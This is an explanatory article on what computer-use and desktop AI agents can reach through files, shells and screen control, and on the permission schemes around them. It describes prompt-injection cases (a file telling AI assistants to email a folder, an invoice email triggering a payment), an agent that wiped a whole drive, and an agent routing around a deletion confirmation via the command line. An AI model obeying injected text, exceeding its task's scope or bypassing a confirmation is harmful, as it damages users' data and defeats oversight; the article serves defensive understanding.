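# The action surface of computer-use and desktop agents: what they can reach, how that grows, and how to map it

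## What is an AI agent's action surface?

An AI agent's action surface is everything it can read, change or trigger with its tools, directly or through something else it can use. The agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model calls tools, which are ordinary software functions, and the program gives it the results. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent security, lists the common tools: web browsing, running code, reading and writing files, calling outside services such as mail and payments, and messaging other agents.

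A model without tools only produces text. If a user asks it to rename a file, it can explain how, but the user has to make the change. An agent can rename the file itself.

### One request, from model to operating system

Suppose a user tells an agent to rename draft.txt to report.txt. Cua's *What is computer use*, the documentation of a company that makes software for such agents, draws the route as a chain from model to harness to tool layer to operating system. The harness is the program around the model, which runs the loop, offers the tools and enforces permissions. The request travels like this:

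1. The harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt holds standing instructions, a list of tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.
2. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text. This one names the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the command `mv draft.txt report.txt`.
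3. The harness compares the call with its rules. It may run the command, refuse it, or stop and ask the user.
4. The tool layer starts the command. The operating system checks whether the account behind it may change that folder. On a personal computer the account is usually the user's own, so the check succeeds and the name changes.
5. The harness adds the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can now request a listing of the folder to confirm the change, or write a closing message, which ends the turn.

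Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, divide the same loop into eight stages, with separate stages for planning and reflection, and note that simple agents skip several of them. At its core, the agent observes, chooses a tool, acts and reads the result. It can repeat these steps many times in one turn, and Bolin says it could make hundreds of tool calls between a request and the closing message.

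The model has no permissions of its own. It can do only what the harness passes on and the operating system allows the agent's account to do. A model that can only produce text in one product may therefore be able to erase a disk in another. Shahriar and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy, noting that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action.

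### The surface as a list of entries

It helps to write the action surface down as a list. Each entry names a resource, an operation, the account that carries it out, and any condition, such as an approval. For an agent with a shell on a laptop and a link to its user's mailbox, a few entries might look like this:

| Resource | Operation | Account used | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in Documents | Read | The user's login | None |
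| Files in Documents | Rename, overwrite, delete | The user's login | User approves each command |
| The user's mailbox | Search and read | The user's mail account | None |
| The user's mailbox | Send | The user's mail account | User approves each message |
| Files on a shared server | Delete, by editing a clean-up script in Documents that a nightly job runs | The administrator account behind the job | User approves the edit; nobody approves the deletion |

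Some access-control systems already use parts of this format. In *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents, a user builds a permission from a resource type, a value that identifies the particular resource, and an action. The same permissions apply whether an agent works through a programming interface or a browser. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that records whether each tool is read-only and whether it needs confirmation.

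The account has its own column because the agent and the person giving the orders may have different rights. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent's account can. Conditions are listed separately for each entry because a safeguard on one tool may not cover another. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (programs that offer an agent more tools through a common standard) have to enforce their own limits.

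"Action surface" has no standard meaning. Engineering Playbook's *Action and Tool Use*, a guide for developers, defines it as the set of effects an agent can produce in the world, which is close to the sense above but leaves out reading. Agentera's documentation uses it more narrowly, for the place a program loads tools into. Other sources use rival terms. NHIMG's *Agent Action Space* covers the systems, data and side effects within an agent's reach, and warns that vendors' definitions vary. NHIMG's *Agentic Surface* also includes delegated credentials and downstream systems. Context Studios' *Agent Tool Surface* counts the tools and interfaces an agent can call, but the number of tools is a poor measure of an agent's reach, because a single shell can give it more reach than fifty narrow functions.

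The action surface differs from the attack surface, an older term that Shahriar and colleagues use for the set of channels through which an attacker can reach an agent. The inbox belongs to both, because the agent can read it and any stranger can write to it. The delete command belongs only to the action surface. Closing every channel to attackers would not shrink the action surface, since the agent could still delete the wrong folder by mistake.

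Blast radius is the damage that one failure can do. It depends on the action surface and on things outside it, such as backups. If an agent uses `mv` to rename a file to report.txt and a file with that name already exists, the command normally replaces the existing file without a warning. The user then loses a day's changes if there is a copy from yesterday, or perhaps the whole document if there is no copy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists as a threat a compromised sub-agent (an agent that does part of a job for another agent) with broader authority than its task requires, so that the damage spreads beyond the task.

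### Permission and authority

A permission screen would show the first four rows of the table but not the nightly script. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how programs can cooperate safely, makes this distinction with the terms "permission" and "authority". Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority is all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs.

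In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to a password file, but he has permission to talk to Alice, who may write to it and writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, even though no list of permissions connects him to it and nobody has broken a rule. In the table, the agent is in Bob's position and the nightly job is in Alice's.

Working out permissions is already harder than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, consider the question of whether there is any way that a certain O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. Authority adds the behavior of every program along the way, and Miller calls an exact calculation intractable. What one can calculate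 is an upper bound:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA (eventual authority) is the set of effects a program will actually be able to cause. TA is an upper bound on EA based on the topology of connections between programs, assuming that each program passes along anything it can. BA is a tighter bound because it also uses what is known about how some of the programs behave. An effect missing from TA is also missing from EA, so TA can reliably rule effects out, at least for open channels (Miller sets covert ones aside). An effect included in TA may or may not be possible. A program can reach everything on its list of current permissions, but the list can't rule anything out, because the program may reach other things through another program.

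The loose bound is usually the prudent choice for a language-model agent, since nobody can predict what the model will do with every input it may read. The tighter bound becomes usable where the agent's actions pass through a conventional program with fixed behavior, such as a mail gateway that delivers only inside the company. Miller's definitions were informal. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal versions of them and of the bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

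### Ambient authority and least privilege

The `mv` command needed access to one file but ran with access to every file its user could reach. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without having to select it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open when the right person walks up. Under Unix file permissions, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential for that request, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

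*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) compares two commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes only those to `cat`. Today `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them for this job. The paper's other example is Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps a saved game, but could search its player's email without breaking any of the system's rules.

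Agents on a user's own machine generally inherit that user's full privileges, according to *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a December 2025 blog post. Solitaire runs with the same privileges, but its code is fixed and doesn't open the user's mail, whereas an agent picks its next action based on whatever is in its prompt.

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which is older than any of these systems. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a program or user should have only the privileges the job requires. They gave two main reasons: an accident or error then does less damage, and there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. In an example elsewhere in their paper, an airline's booking clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names the clerk supplies, but cannot print the full passenger list. For the renaming job, least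 privilege would mean allowing only the rename operation, in one folder, with no access to a mailbox.

Miller notes that the principle of least privilege can mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. An agent may only have permission to edit a single script, but if an administrator's job runs that script every night, the agent can use it to do anything the job is permitted to do.

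### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler there a license to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler held the license, the operating system let it write the output there, and the billing information was lost.

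Hardy traces the fault to authority from two sources. The compiler needed the license to write its statistics and the user's rights to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each. The code that wrote the output had been correct, but it "became wrong" when someone added the license. A new grant of authority can likewise make a safe agent setup unsafe.

Hardy's staff first patched the system with a call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to favor capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for one of the user's own files, and the compiler would write to that file without using its own license.

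### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler received a bad file name in the place meant for file names, but an agent can receive a bad instruction anywhere in what it reads. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an agent to rename every file in a folder to match its contents. The agent has to open the files, and one of them, which was downloaded, contains a line telling AI assistants to email the whole folder to a certain address. The harness adds that line to the prompt that already contains the user's request.

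In Bolin's account of Codex, each message in the prompt is labeled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and tool output has its own type. But the model works on a single sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text, and computes its reply from all of them together. The labels influence that reply but don't enforce anything. In the processor that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, by contrast, one bit marks whether the running program is privileged. While the bit is off, the hardware blocks any attempt by the program to change its memory limits, whatever the program contains. A language model has no equivalent of that bit. Training can make a model follow stray instructions less often, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore them, and measured rates vary with the model and the attack.

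Better labels would not solve the problem either, because some data is supposed to direct the agent. A user who says "follow the steps in setup.txt" wants the agent to obey the file. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the input of such agents as mixed-trust by default, meaning that the user's intent, harmless interface text and an attacker's words can all arrive in one stream. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

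An agent compromised by prompt injection is a confused deputy, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an example through a chain of systems. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the original task's read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The final service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

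*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes that prompt injection can mislead a model and examines how the harness handles the resulting tool call. Giving an agent a refund tool allows it to call that function, but the harness still needs to check whether each refund's amount and recipient are within the rules. Without that check, someone who injects instructions through an email can decide who gets a refund and how much.

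## What can an agent reach through files and commands?

An agent that runs commands on a user's computer normally has the same file access as that user. It cannot open another person's home folder or change core system files without an administrator's password. But it can read and write nearly everything the user has made or saved, and on a laptop with one owner, those are the files that matter most.

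### What a user's files contain

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists what a desktop commonly holds besides documents: browser cookies, SSH keys, API tokens, code repositories and access to internal services. Some of these are small files that give access to other systems. An SSH key lets its holder log in to another computer, and an API token lets a program use an online service as the user. Developers' tools often keep both as plain text in hidden folders inside the home folder. A browser profile, the folder where a browser stores its history and settings, also holds the cookies that websites use to recognize a user who has already signed in.

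Encryption protects some of the credentials stored in files. Browsers encrypt saved passwords with a key that the operating system protects, so a copy of the password file isn't enough to read them. SSH keys without a passphrase and passwords saved in a plain text file have no such protection.

Synced folders and backups matter mostly because they affect how much an agent can destroy. A sync program copies every change, including deletions, to the cloud and to the user's other devices. If an agent empties a synced folder, the other copies disappear too, although most services keep deleted files for a limited time. A backup drive is safer unplugged, because the account the agent runs under may be able to erase it while it is connected.

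Write access can also let an agent run commands. On a Mac, the shell normally runs the commands in a file called `.zshrc` each time the user opens a Terminal window. An agent whose only tool writes files in the home folder could add a command to that file, and the shell would later run it with the user's rights. In Miller's terms, the agent's permission covers only editing text, but its authority extends to running commands.

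### What a command line adds

A file tool performs only the operations its developer wrote. If the tool takes a path and returns a file's contents, the harness can compare the path with a list of allowed folders before each call. A shell accepts any command, and the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. For example, the harness cannot tell from the line `python3 tidy.py` which files the script will open or delete.

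The shell also lets the agent use programs that log in with the user's saved credentials. Suppose a user asks an agent to publish changes to a website, and the agent runs `git push`. Git, a program that tracks versions of code, finds the user's saved key, connects to a server and updates the code there. The agent never opens the key itself, and the laptop's file permissions don't show that the agent can change code on the server. A cloud provider's command-line tool works similarly, and it may be able to delete a company's database.

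If no installed program does the job, the agent can write or download one and run it, so a list of installed programs doesn't set a limit on what the agent can do through a shell. The command `npm install`, for example, fetches a JavaScript package and the packages it depends on, and may run their setup scripts. It usually needs no administrator's password, because the files go into the user's own folders. The new code runs with the user's rights, and quite possibly nobody has read it.

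Commands can also use the network. An agent with only a file tool can read a tax return, and the text goes to the company that runs the model, but the agent cannot send it anywhere else. With a shell, it can run `curl`, a standard program for web requests, and upload the file to any server that accepts it.

A sandbox can remove some of these powers and leave others. The security firm Pluto Security analyzed an earlier version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and found that the agent could install packages from its shell but not visit arbitrary websites. When the firm had the agent run `curl` against a test site, the request failed. Connections to GitHub and to the software package libraries PyPI and npm could still pass through a proxy that checked each address against a list.

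### How much of this a task uses

Huang and colleagues measured the difference between what a desktop exposes and what tasks need. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and programming tools. For several kinds of task, including browser and coding work, they recorded which files were accessed and which system calls were made when Agent S3, an agent that operates a graphical desktop, did a task and when a person did the same task. A system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The researchers compared these records with everything available on an unrestricted machine.

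That baseline included more than 400 system calls and more than 100,000 files. The agent and the person each used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than the baseline. Huang and colleagues conclude that giving such agents access to the whole system is unnecessary and risky.

The file gap is persuasive evidence of excess access, but it doesn't measure danger. Many of the files on any desktop belong to the operating system and its applications, and few tasks would touch them or users miss them. A quarter of 400 calls is still about 100, and an agent that edits documents needs the calls that open and write files, which are enough to ruin the only copy of a thesis. The recordings also cover only what an agent used during benchmark tasks, so they don't show what it would have used after a mistake or a prompt injection, when the unused access would matter.

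Predicting what a task will need is also harder than recording it afterward. TClone, the paper's system, records what each application accesses while a person operates it, then limits an agent's copy of the desktop to the same access. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these records are incomplete, because agents also use Python scripts and tools such as xdotool, which simulates a mouse and keyboard. The paper leaves changing system settings and installing packages to a separate policy because the access they need is so irregular. It evaluates speed and memory use but does not report how many tasks still succeed under the limits, or how many harmful actions the limits stop.

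### Protected folders on a Mac

macOS adds a second check to the account's permissions. Since version 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to access files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), an article from a website about Macs, adds removable drives, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups to the list. It describes how the check works in macOS 26.4:

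1. An app asks to list a folder's contents or to open a file for reading.
2. The request goes to a background service called sandboxd.
3. That service queries Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the part of macOS that stores the user's privacy decisions.
4. TCC looks for an approval that covers the folder, runs checks on the app, including its signature, and returns a yes or no.

If the user picks the file, by dragging it or through the Open dialog, macOS treats the choice as approval.

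Apple's description uses the phrase "accessing files", but The Eclectic Light Company found that the check covers only reading. Its test app could write files into protected folders without consent, wherever the user's account had write permission. The system is designed to keep data private and protects poorly against damage. If a user denies an agent access to Documents, the agent can't read the folder but may still be able to put files there.

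Command-line programs have no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS attributes their requests to the app responsible for them, usually Terminal. A user who wants to give one command-line tool wider access has to give that access to Terminal, and every other tool run there gets it too. This includes any coding agent the user starts in Terminal and the scripts it runs.

### Full Disk Access

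The widest file permission on a Mac is Full Disk Access. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* defines it as access to all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, Time Machine backups, and certain administrative settings for all users. The user must turn it on for each app in System Settings. It does not make the app an administrator or let it control the screen. macOS has separate permissions for the screen, called Accessibility and Screen Recording.

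Apple wrote in a post of October 2, 2026, that the Full Disk Access permission "largely sidesteps" its privacy controls so that backup apps can work (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*). People also grant it to other software, and *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) mentions disk utilities, Terminal and Sketch, a design program. Because Full Disk Access opens the Messages database, it is also part of a dispute over whether Meta's Muse agent read a journalist's messages without permission. Apple promised additional controls in the October post, and *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (Dent, 2026) reports that they arrived in November.

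Before macOS 27, a program with Full Disk Access could have given itself other permissions by changing the database of the user's privacy decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder described this kind of indirect route with their question about O'Hara and file X. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a blog post, explains that macOS 27 moved the database to a place where an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer change it.

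The same version of macOS began to protect the data folders of certain apps. The post describes how Terminal could no longer read a Firefox profile but could still read the folder of MacPass, a password manager. Apple had put Firefox on a built-in list of protected apps but had left MacPass off. A user who wants to know what an agent can read may therefore have to check each app.

### Why an iPhone has no such permission

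On an iPhone, Apple puts each third-party app in its own sandbox with its own home directory. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that an app cannot access files stored by other apps, and that it can get information beyond its own only through services the system provides, such as access to photos and contacts. None of these services gives an app access to the whole disk, so there is no full-disk access for a user to turn on.

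Gruber notes that an iPhone user can agree to everything an app like Muse requests and the app still won't be able to read that user's email or encrypted messages, while a Mac user who does the same gives it access to almost everything on the startup drive. The Mac's broader access is useful because backup programs and developers' tools need to work across other programs' files. An agent that tidies a whole disk needs it too, and could not do its job as an iPhone app.

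### Separate accounts on Windows

An ordinary desktop program on Windows runs under the user's account, and the account's permissions determine which files it can open. Windows doesn't normally show a consent prompt when the program opens the user's Documents folder. A coding agent that someone starts from a Windows command line has the same access.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a different arrangement for the company's own agent feature, Copilot Actions. Its agents run under their own accounts, which Windows creates only when the user turns the feature on. A separate account lets Windows give the agent fewer rights than the user has, and lets anyone reading the system's records tell the agent's actions from the user's. In the preview version, the agent could reach a limited set of the user's folders.

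Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) lists six folders that AI agents in Windows 11 can request access to: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft's documentation was at first unclear about whether turning on the feature gave access automatically, but by December 2025 the company had clarified that Windows asks the user first. The list excludes the hidden folders where developers' tools keep keys, but for many people it covers almost all their important documents.

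The agent also gets its own workspace, a separate Windows session in which it can use apps while the user works in another. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes this as more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The two sessions share one copy of Windows, so their separation depends on that copy enforcing the boundary between accounts.

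### Claude Cowork's folders and virtual machine

Published accounts of Cowork disagree about where it runs because Anthropic changed the design. The version that Pluto Security examined ran in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. When the agent needed a folder, the user had to approve the request in a dialog before the folder appeared inside the virtual machine. Pluto found few restrictions within the virtual machine, where the main service ran with full administrative rights, so protection of the Mac depended mostly on the virtual machine's isolation from it.

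On July 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a beta of remote sessions. Tasks now run in the cloud by default, in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that has no route to the user's home or company network. *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives October 6 as the changeover date for the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. On those plans, only tasks started on the user's computer before that date still run locally. The virtual machine is still used in some cases. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a switch between cloud and local sessions for some users and explains how to restart the virtual machine's service on Windows.

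A cloud session reaches the user's computer through the Claude Desktop app, which has to be open. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* sets out what each part can touch:

| Part of Cowork | Where it runs | What it can reach on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Code and shell commands | Anthropic's servers; in local sessions, a virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has connected |
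| Computer use (control of the screen) | The user's own desktop | Whatever the approved apps can open, including files outside connected folders |
| Local MCP servers | The user's own computer | Whatever any other program the user runs can reach |

Only the first row depends on which folders the user connects. If a user connects a folder called Invoices and then approves a file manager for computer use, Cowork can reach the rest of the home folder through the file manager.

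Moving the work to the cloud protects the computer from the code that Claude writes, but it doesn't protect the files in a connected folder from Claude. Anthropic says that isolation limits where the code runs but doesn't affect what Claude can read or do with the access it has. Working in the cloud also reduces privacy, since any local file that a cloud session opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

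Within connected folders, Claude can read, write and permanently delete files. By default, Cowork shows a prompt before a permanent deletion, and the user must select "Allow". The prompt does not cover computer use, so Claude can delete files without it by clicking in an approved app. Anthropic's description of the prompt does not mention overwriting, which can also destroy a document. Anthropic advises users to create a dedicated working folder and keep backups.

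### Losing a drive without an attacker

In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, reported losing the contents of an entire drive. The user had asked the agent to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a program can recreate. By the user's account, the agent ran the Windows command `rmdir`, which removes folders, on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project's folder. A defense against prompt injection would not have prevented the loss, because the agent was acting on a harmless request from the user.

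The wrong path was only part of the cause. The agent had rights over the whole drive, although its job concerned one folder. The user had chosen Turbo mode, which let the agent run commands without approval, and `rmdir` deletes files without moving them to the Recycle Bin. A deletion tool confined to the project folder would have rejected the path. An approval prompt would have given the user a chance to notice it, though a person who approves many commands in a row can easily miss one wrong path.

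Recovery is the other defense. TClone saves a version of the whole desktop before an agent starts, gives the agent a separate copy to work in, and can return that copy to an earlier state after a bad action. If the agent erases a folder in its copy, the user's original still has it. Huang and colleagues note that this protection does not cover effects outside the computer, such as a sent email or a payment.

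## What can an agent do by controlling the screen?

An agent that controls the screen can do nearly everything its user could do by hand, in almost any app the user can open. Developers call this computer use. It doesn't require the app's maker to build anything for agents, so it also works in programs that no command or connector can operate.

### One cycle of computer use

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a delivery address in an old order-tracking program. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a cycle that would go like this:

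1. The harness sends the model the task and a tool for operating the screen. The model often requests a screenshot before anything else.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image.
3. The model picks a target, here the address field, and returns an action with a position, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top. It can also type, press keys, scroll, drag or wait.
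4. The harness carries out the action, and the program reacts as it would to the user's own mouse.
5. The harness captures the screen again and sends the new image. The cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions.

An earlier version of OpenAI's tool returned one action at a time. The current version can return several, which the harness runs in order before taking the next screenshot. So the model may click a field, type an address and press Enter without any check that the click landed in the right field.

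Some agents also use the accessibility tree, a description of each window that the operating system provides for screen readers. It lists buttons, fields and text by name and position, so the model doesn't have to work them out from pixels. Apps that draw their own controls may leave some out of the tree, and the model then has to find those in the screenshot. Screenshots can also lose detail when an agent shrinks them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reduces a 16-inch MacBook Pro's screen from 3456×2234 pixels to about 1372×887 before sending it, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, and this can make small text unreadable.

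### What the two macOS permissions expose

On a Mac, both Claude Code and Codex need two permissions to control the screen. Screen Recording lets the agent's app capture the screen, and Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll. Each permission gives access to more than the app the agent is working in.

With the macOS Screen Recording setting turned on, an agent can capture everything visible, including a message preview in a notification or a spreadsheet in a half-covered window. The setting also covers system audio, as OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT's screenshot tool show. Claude Code captures less by hiding other apps while it works and leaving its own terminal window out of screenshots. Hiding an app doesn't stop its notifications, so it is sensible to silence them first.

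The macOS Accessibility permission exists so that assistive software can operate a Mac for people who can't use a mouse or keyboard. That software has to read the screen as well as control it, and any other app with the permission can do the same. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT feature that uses the permission to read text editors, code editors and the last 200 lines of open terminal panes, where a command may have printed a password. An older version of Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, written for macOS 11, warned that apps with the permission could also access contacts, calendars and other information.

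Refusing the Screen Recording permission doesn't prevent software from tracking what the user does. Computer History, an optional ChatGPT feature, builds a timeline of the user's work from clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. 9to5Mac reports that it replaced a preview version based on screenshots, and IT Brief Australia notes that it doesn't need the Screen Recording permission. The user can exclude particular apps and websites, but OpenAI's software enforces those exclusions.

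*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) describes a single switch in macOS 27.2 called "Device Control and Data Access". Apple's explanation mentions sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app. In macOS 27.3, Apple is splitting the switch into an Accessibility permission for assistive technology and a "System and App Protection Override" for automation tools. Users will be able to give an automation tool access to Mail but not Messages.

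Apple told developers about the split on November 16, 2026, while macOS 27.3 was in beta, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). With the single switch, the boundary between apps depends on the agent's harness. Once the operating system enforces that boundary, a fault in the harness alone should no longer give the agent access to every app.

### Why agents try the screen last

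Anthropic calls computer use the broadest and slowest of Claude's tools. It is meant for things nothing else can reach, such as phone simulators, hardware control panels and company programs with no programming interface. Claude Code tries its tools in this order:

1. An MCP server for the service, if the user has one
2. The command line, if a shell command can do the task
3. The user's Chrome browser, if the task is on the web and the user has set up Anthropic's extension
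4. The screen

Cowork similarly uses connectors first, then a browser, then the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives speed and reliability as the reasons. Fetching messages through a Slack connector takes seconds, while clicking through the Slack app takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI also recommends using a plugin or MCP server instead of the screen when an app has one.

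The order usually puts the narrower tool first, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach. A user who disconnects the Slack connector but stays signed in to the Slack app has removed only one way for the agent to reach the messages. With computer use turned on, Claude may ask to open the app instead. An app may also allow more actions than its connector. A mail connector might only search messages, while the mail program can also send and delete them and set up automatic forwarding.

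### Approval app by app

Neither Claude nor Codex gets access to every app at once. Claude Code shows a prompt the first time it needs an app in a session. The prompt names the app, lists any extra access such as the clipboard, and shows how many other apps Claude Code will hide. For apps with broad reach, it also warns that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving shell access, or that Finder can read or write any file.

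Anthropic's *Desktop application* sets out fixed levels of control for different kinds of app, while OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a page of the Codex documentation, excludes some apps altogether:

| | Claude Code in the desktop app | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| How long an approval can last | One session, or 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch, which takes tasks from a phone | Until the user removes it, if the user chose "Always allow" |
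| Terminals | Click and scroll, but no typing | No access |
| Browsers | View only | Can operate pages, including ones where the user is signed in |
| Most other apps | Full control | Can use windows, menus, the keyboard and the clipboard |

Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve macOS security prompts. But it has an optional mode for working after the user has locked the Mac, in which it briefly unlocks the Mac while covering every display. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again. The cover protects against people nearby, but it also stops anyone at the Mac from watching what the agent does. Cowork is also less visible, because on recent versions of macOS it works in background windows by default while the user does something else.

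OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that company administrators can block Codex from using any desktop app that isn't on a list, and can stop employees from saving permanent approvals. On Windows, a rule for an ordinary program checks its verified publisher, so renaming another program's file doesn't get around it.

An approval covers the whole app because it is hard to set rules for single clicks. The harness receives a position on the screen, which may hold a Save button in one window and a Delete button in another. A harness that also reads the accessibility tree can look up the button's name, if the app supplies one, but it can't tell much about what the click will do from a name like "OK".

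Both companies therefore rely partly on the model to recognize a risky step. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask the user immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment, and to let the user complete a password change. It supplies text that developers can add to the agent's instructions for this. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid moving money and entering sensitive data, but warns users not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps.

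### Does computer use bypass the permission checks?

In *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Borah (2026) argues that an attacker could use prompt injection to make Cowork touch any open app, including password managers and terminals. The article has a section headed "Computer Use Has No Permission Checks". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published it as a guest article in July 2026. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents.

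The heading doesn't accurately describe the current product. According to Anthropic's documents, a prompt appears before Claude uses each app, users can add apps to a block list, and investment and cryptocurrency apps are blocked by default. In Claude Code, Claude can't type into a terminal, even an approved one.

However, Borah's claim has a basis in Anthropic's own warning that Claude navigates the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". The same page describes the prompt for each app. The two statements are compatible if the warning refers to individual actions. Cowork's file checks and isolated environment don't cover what Claude clicks in an approved app. Anthropic scans for signs of prompt injection, but a scan can miss an attack and doesn't limit what an approved app can do.

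An agent can also affect apps the user hasn't approved. If Claude clicks a link in an approved mail program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening some links is enough to trigger an action, such as confirming a subscription.

Borah advised companies to consider disabling computer use until they can list the apps it may use. Anthropic doesn't offer computer use on its Team and Enterprise plans, so for Claude the advice mainly concerns employees with personal subscriptions. Codex already offers such a list.

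### One effect, several routes

A rule that covers only the screen can fail even if it works perfectly there. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy its customer database but wants a person to confirm every deletion. Its developers add a confirmation window to the Delete button. The agent may still have four other ways to delete record 118:

| Route | What the agent does | Does the window appear? |
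|---|---|---|
| Screen | Selects the record and clicks Delete | Yes |
| Command line | Runs the database's delete command | No |
| Programming interface | Sends a deletion request to the server | No |
| Script | Runs a clean-up script that includes the record | No |
| MCP server | Calls a tool that deletes records | No |

No attacker is necessary. An agent that can't get past the window may try the command line simply to finish its task.

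OpenAI excludes terminals from Codex's screen control for a related reason. Codex's shell commands go through its sandbox and approval settings, but the same command typed into a Terminal window would not. Blocking terminals removes the most obvious way around those controls, though other apps can run code too. Spreadsheet programs can run macros, for example, and Claude Code gives the agent full control of most apps other than browsers, trading platforms, terminals and programming tools.

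Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, a paper from October, propose attaching the rule to the effect instead of the route. For the customer database, their method would work as follows:

1. The company lists every route to a deletion and verifies that each one passes through a common checkpoint.
2. When the agent requests a deletion, software translates the request into a standard description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation and the record. A click and a command that do the same thing get the same description.
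3. The checkpoint compares that description with the agent's permissions, notes the record's current version and issues a ticket for this one route.
4. Just before the deletion, the checkpoint repeats the translation and the checks. If the record has changed, it refuses. If the agent has switched from the screen to the command line, it cancels the ticket and the agent has to request a new one.
5. The database returns a receipt. If the receipt goes missing, the system reports the outcome as unknown, because the deletion may have happened.

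A ticket is tied to one route, even when another route would have the same effect, because routes can have different default settings. An approval given for one set of defaults shouldn't carry over to another.

Zhu and Wang built a test version with 12 kinds of effect, each reachable by five routes. They ran 1,732 scripted scenarios through it in each of two software setups, and both setups gave the expected result every time. They then removed parts of the method to find out what each part contributed:

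| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly, out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 576 (33.3%) |
| One shared policy for all routes | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full method | 1,732 (100%) |

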